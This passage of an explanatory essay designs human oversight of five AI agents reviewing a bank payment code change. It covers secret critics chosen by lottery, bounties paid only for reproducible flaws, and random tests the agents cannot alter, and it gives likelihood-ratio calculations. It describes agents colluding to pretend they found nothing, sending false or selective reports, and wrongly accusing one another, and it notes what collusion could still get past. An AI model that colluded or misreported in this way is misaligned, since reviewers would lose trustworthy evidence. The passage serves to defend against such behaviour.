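False alarms waste time, and a stream of weak objections could also leave a reviewer unsure what to believe. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, a dissenting adviser made participants less willing to follow correct panels as well as mistaken ones. Agents may also wrongly accuse one another, as happened to GPT-5 in the AI Village. An overseer can limit both problems by acting only on objections that include something anyone can rerun, such as an input that makes the program fail.

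Assigned dissent can fail if a colluder gets the job and pretends to find nothing. If two of the five agents collude, a lottery for one critic picks a colluder 40% of the time, while a lottery for two critics picks both colluders only 10% of the time. Rewards fail when collusion is worth more to the agent than the bounty, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the treasure chest.

### Five agents and one code change

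A reviewer of the change to the bank's payment software could combine several of these designs:

1. The reviewer reads the riskiest part of the change and writes down a verdict on it before opening any report.
2. Five agents review the change in separate environments, without memory of earlier reviews. They run on models whose errors overlapped least on old changes with known flaws.
3. A lottery picks two of the agents to search for flaws. They earn a reward only for flaws that someone else can reproduce, and the other agents do not know who they are.
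4. Each agent commits to a verdict and its evidence before seeing any other report. Each can also contact the reviewer privately.
5. The reviewer then picks 20 parts of the change at random and tests them with tools that the agents can't alter.
6. A reproduced flaw blocks the change, however many agents approved it. An objection that nobody can settle goes to a second human reviewer.

| Part of the arrangement | Failure it covers | What can still get past it |
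|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own verdict first | Deference to a unanimous panel | A flaw outside the part the reviewer read |
| Separate agents | Copying and pressure from peers | An answer settled in advance |
| Models with different errors | A blind spot in one model | A misconception that all the models share |
| Two secret critics | Approval without a real search | Critics who both collude |
| Random tests | False or selective reports | A flaw in very few places |
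| One reproduced flaw blocks approval | A colluding majority | Collusion by everyone who found the flaw |

The arrangement leaves out the surprisingly popular rule and peer prediction because a group that controls all five reports can satisfy both without examining the code.

The random tests help because their results don't depend on the agents' honesty. Suppose an unsafe change would fail tests in 10% of its parts and a safe one in none. Twenty passed tests are then about 8 times as likely if the change is safe as if it is unsafe. Five unanimous "safe" reports had a likelihood ratio of about 7 when there was a 5% chance of collusion. If the tests and reports are independent, the combined ratio is about 59, which raises the probability that the change is safe from 50% to 98%. If the reviewer knew that the agents were colluding, their reports would add nothing, but the tests alone would still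 raise the probability to 89%.

If only one of 200 parts has the flaw, however, 20 clean tests have a ratio of just 1.1, and the decision again depends almost entirely on the agents' reports. One faulty line in payment software can lose money, so the reviewer should test every part that moves or records money and randomly sample only the rest.
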